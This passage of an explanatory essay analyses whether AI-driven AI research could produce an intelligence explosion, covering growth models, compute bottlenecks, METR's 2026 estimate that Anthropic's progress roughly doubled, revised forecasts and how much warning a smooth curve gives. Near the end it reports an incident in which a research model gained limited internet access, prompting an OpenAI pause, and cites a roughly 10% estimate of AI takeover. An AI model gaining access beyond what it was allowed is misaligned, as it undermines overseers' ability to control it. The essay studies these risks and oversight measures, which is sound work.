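| 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 3.8, 2.4, 1.5 |

It is easy to mix them up when reading the literature, because Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent.

Many models of an intelligence explosion have a vertical asymptote, a date by which modelled capability has passed every finite level. The equation above has one whenever *p* is greater than 1. Ord's main correction is to show that the asymptote comes from the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite on every date.

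He also points out that the feedback comes in rounds. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the growth curve has no vertical asymptote, however large those amounts are.

The difference is large even in the example where *p* is 1.5. If the gains feed back once a month, capability after 20 months is 43 times its starting level, compared with 1,800 times if they feed back continuously. The continuous formula reaches infinity before month 24, when capability with monthly feedback is about 700 times its starting level and growing faster every month.

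Growth has an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Generations of two years, one year, six months and so on shrink fast enough, because they add up to four years, but generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while the generations got shorter, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off.

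This is only mildly reassuring because, as Ord says, a constant tenfold speed-up would already bring a decade of progress every year. Nobody can confirm an approaching asymptote from measurements over a limited period, since the asymptote depends on what happens at levels of capability that no system has reached.

### Would research run short of computing power?

AI researchers have to run experiments to find better algorithms. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power.

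In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated how much this matters. By their figures, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025 and its staff 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and staff one-third, so total research input also grew a little more than threefold a year, which puts *r* just under 1. But once AIs do the research on fixed hardware, only the labour input keeps growing, which cuts the effective *r* by a factor of three, to about 0.3. Their estimates based on counts of published papers were mostly above 1, and the same correction brings those below 1 too.

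The calculation assumes that extra thinking can always partly make up for missing experiments. If it can't, fixed hardware stops the explosion whatever *r* is.

Eth and Davidson reply that experiments would need less computing power as software became more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on things like prompting, which need few large experiments. But Eth and Davidson concede that fixed hardware might make good ideas run out faster, because in the past each increase in computing power let people try algorithms that had not been practical before.

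The main disagreement is over how much weight to give computing power. Ho and Whitfill base their two-thirds on the share of research budgets spent on computing, which is a good guide only if markets are competitive. At that weight, a researcher with a tenth of the computing power would work almost 80% more slowly. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would be only 40% slower, which implies a weight of about 0.22. Putting 0.22 into Ho and Whitfill's formula gives an effective *r* of about 0.9, so even the researchers' more optimistic guess doesn't quite produce an explosion from the OpenAI figures. To predict one, you would also have to accept Eth and Davidson's argument that efficiency figures miss much of the progress in software.

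Ho and Whitfill would like to settle this with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing what they produce. That seems much better than arguing over spending shares and interviews, though they warn that only a few organisations could afford to test ideas at the largest scale.

They also want to know how much software progress comes from better data, because relying on data could make a software-only explosion less likely. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than new architectures did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and ways of generating synthetic text, which is ordinary machine-learning work. If so, AIs could do it too, although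 this wouldn't help with the shortage of chips.

Another answer is that hardware wouldn't stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that feed into each other, along with an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies to the infinite growth, but the result shows that a software loop too weak to explode by itself could be part of a larger loop that does.

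Training time also limits the speed-up, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest spending part of each efficiency gain on speed. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it better. This shortens the time between model generations, but only until training runs can't get any shorter.

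The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. Better tools for dividing up and coordinating work can raise this limit. The usual models still hold if these tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows. If the tools improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or doesn't happen. In Trammell's model, a historical *r* below 1 still rules out a software explosion, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one.

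The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that we may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong. The shortfall he finds is larger than the factor of three or so in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI calculation, though the two calculations may not measure the feedback in the same way.

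### The odds before 2029

People who know these arguments well still disagree about what to expect. In November 2026 Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarizes Erdil as giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo as giving more than 50%. In the interview, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

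Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in the software-only loop. For a very large explosion, the feedback has to continue through many tenfold improvements on a fixed pool of computing power, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence is good enough to expect that. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI does all the research. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

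Kokotajlo also thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. His forecast therefore depends on both early automation and strong feedback. Better estimates of *r* would help in judging how strong the feedback will be, but not when the automation will happen.

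## Measured acceleration in 2026 and the time it leaves to react

Most estimates of *r* come from years when people did nearly all of the research. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, looked for the feedback directly by sending staff to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was already using AI heavily. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

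METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

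METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

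When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

METR found an acceleration, but one that falls far short of a discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure. Two years of progress in one year puts Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend, and a moderate discontinuity starts at ten years ahead.

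It is harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgment for the 80% estimate.

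### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR, but she had no part in this project and hadn't seen the redacted material.

If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the required labour speed-up at roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about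 12 times.

The squaring depends on the weight given to computing power, and Ho and Whitfill disagree with Forethought about that weight. Before the last adjustment, the required speed-up in labour is 8 to 27 times with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds, but only about 2.4 to 4 times with Forethought's 0.22. The staff's figure can't settle the matter, because people are bad at judging their own productivity. Counts of output have problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

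Google DeepMind had reached a very different conclusion about itself a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had taken over some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

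The two findings can both be right, since they concern different companies and METR's figure was lower when it included everyone. But on 29 November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This seems to conflict with the October report. It could reflect a change since then, or a looser use of the term, which Ord would apply even when AI only helps with the code. Because "a major factor" isn't a measurement, the report remains the better evidence about Google up to October.

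### Why outsiders see steps

A company keeps improving its models between releases, but outsiders learn how good they are only when one comes out. Even if progress is smooth, the public record will show sudden jumps, with larger jumps after longer gaps between releases.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on an index of model intelligence, 23 more than Google's previous large model, which had come out over seven months earlier. One of Google's smaller "Flash" models had reached 41 in the meantime, so the 23-point jump becomes two steps of 11 and 12 points when the smaller models are included.

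The same thing happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* asks whether its jump was temporary, since a model trained with unusually large amounts of computing power might bring future progress forward, after which the pace would fall back. Todd raised the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointing out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use. He also thought Anthropic might have just been catching up, since it had been behind on the index. At that point he didn't think a feedback loop in research explained the jump.

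Later data made the one-off explanations less convincing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that with public models alone, you could argue for a single step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. With the internal models added to fill the gaps, the points lie along a steepening curve. Including more recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If Mythos had been a one-off, the later models should have lowered the estimate.

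Single tests can also create the appearance of a jump. The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, when it launched in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. These two scores can make it look as if AI suddenly learned to reason during those eight months.

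But a test score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve even if the underlying ability rises in a straight line. Suppose the odds of solving a task grow by the same factor every month, and the score rises from 1% to 79% in eight months. Measured every two months, the score would be 1%, 4%, 16%, 46% and 79%. The last four months would account for 63 of the 78 points gained, even though the odds grew at the same rate in every month. After another four months, the score would be about 99%, and the test would be nearly useless for measuring further progress.

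An index of many tests is better because some stay informative when others are too easy or too hard, but it still needs hard tests at the top. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is happening just when we need to track them.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

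Progress can double in speed without being able to keep speeding up on its own. Anthropic's measured gains came while AI companies were still buying more chips and hiring more people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether progress would still speed up if those inputs stopped growing. If it would, they call it self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

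Their test uses points on Epoch's index, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. One more point takes about 15% more effective compute, and with fixed chips that has to come from better algorithms.
2. The paper takes *r* to be about 1, so making algorithms 15% more efficient requires about 15% more research effort to keep up the pace.
3. If a model that is one point better raises research productivity by 15%, it supplies that extra effort itself. Anything above 15% makes progress accelerate.

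The gain in the third step is hard to measure, and the paper gives only a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%, which is below the threshold.

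But 9% is an average over a period when the return per point was probably rising, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The newer twelvefold figure gives some idea of how close the threshold might be, since going from fourfold to twelvefold within eight points would be a gain of 15% a point. That rate shouldn't be taken at face value, because labour is only part of research and the figures are still self-reported, but it means the 9% average offers little reassurance about late 2026.

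The acceleration could also become self-sustaining for a while and then stop. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that step, the whole process can't become more than twice as efficient, because the other step still needs as much computing power as before. The paper calls such episodes "growth spurts" and considers them likely. On a graph, the early part of a spurt would look just like the start of an explosion. Mowshowitz interprets METR as having found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, so outsiders can't judge where METR looked or how thoroughly.

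Progress might also stay narrow. AI research involves many tasks whose results a computer can check, and models might get much better at these without improving as much at messier work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it can't rule this out. In November, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled, and narrow progress would help explain that.

### The new forecasts

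METR's report changed some people's forecasts a lot. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, had published forecasts less than three months earlier. Even under its most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The group now estimated that AI had reached that speedup (80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7).

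Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which roughly means that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

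They put the milestone in mid-2028 by extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report, and in late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI has automated. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from the same company. The full model had also just failed badly, for reasons that were still unclear.

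February 2027 is the least reliable of these dates, since it depends most on that model.

Christiano's forecast also became much more urgent. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

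His own 2018 test would probably class such a takeoff as fast. The test counts a takeoff as slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. At 3% growth, output rises by only about 13% in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and output doubled during the following year, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast. A slow takeoff could instead begin with, for example, two years of 3% growth followed by two years at about 37%, which would double output over four years without doubling it in any single year.

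Either way, superintelligence would arrive before weaker AI had transformed the economy, contrary to what Christiano expected in 2018. His new forecast doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, so Yudkowsky hasn't won that argument. But Christiano now sees about a one-in-three chance of getting very little of the economic warning he once expected.

### How much warning a smooth curve gives

A smooth curve sounds safer than a jump because people can see it coming. How much that helps depends on when they sound the alarm and how long they take to respond. The curve with a growth exponent of 1.5 and a first doubling of six months shows the problem:

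| Doublings before the alarm | Month of the alarm | Months until the formula's limit | Months for the next four doublings | The same four at a steady six months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 15.4 | 24 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 24 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 24 |

If an alarm goes off after four doublings, about five months remain before the formula reaches infinity. As Ord points out, no real system would get there, so the time the next four doublings take is a better guide. They take 3.8 months, compared with 24 on the steady curve. If the gains feed back only once a month, they take about five and a half months, which is still little time to react.

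Anthropic's safety policy includes an alarm of this kind, according to Cotra. Progress crosses the threshold if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On the curve above, growth is twice as fast after two doublings. After an alarm at that point, the next four doublings would take 7.7 months. Nobody has measured the real exponent, and the true curve could be much gentler.

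The events of 2026 suggest how long it takes to notice that AI research is accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

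METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. Capability grows by about half in 16 weeks on the steady curve, but almost two and a half times in the 16 weeks after the second doubling on the steep curve. METR was also well placed to notice, because it had access to internal data that almost nobody outside these companies sees.

Acting can be much quicker, at least within one company. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But the pause followed a specific incident, which showed the company that something had gone wrong. A steepening curve involves no such incident, and people can argue about the trend for months, as they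 did over Mythos.

The pause lasted eleven days. On the steep curve, the ninth doubling takes about as long, so if a committee took eleven days to reach a decision at that point, the system's capability would roughly double in the meantime.

A longer pause would need more than a halt order. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Christiano doubts that companies could safely hold back a very powerful system for long, because their security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the system or the methods for building it. He wants them to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect both.
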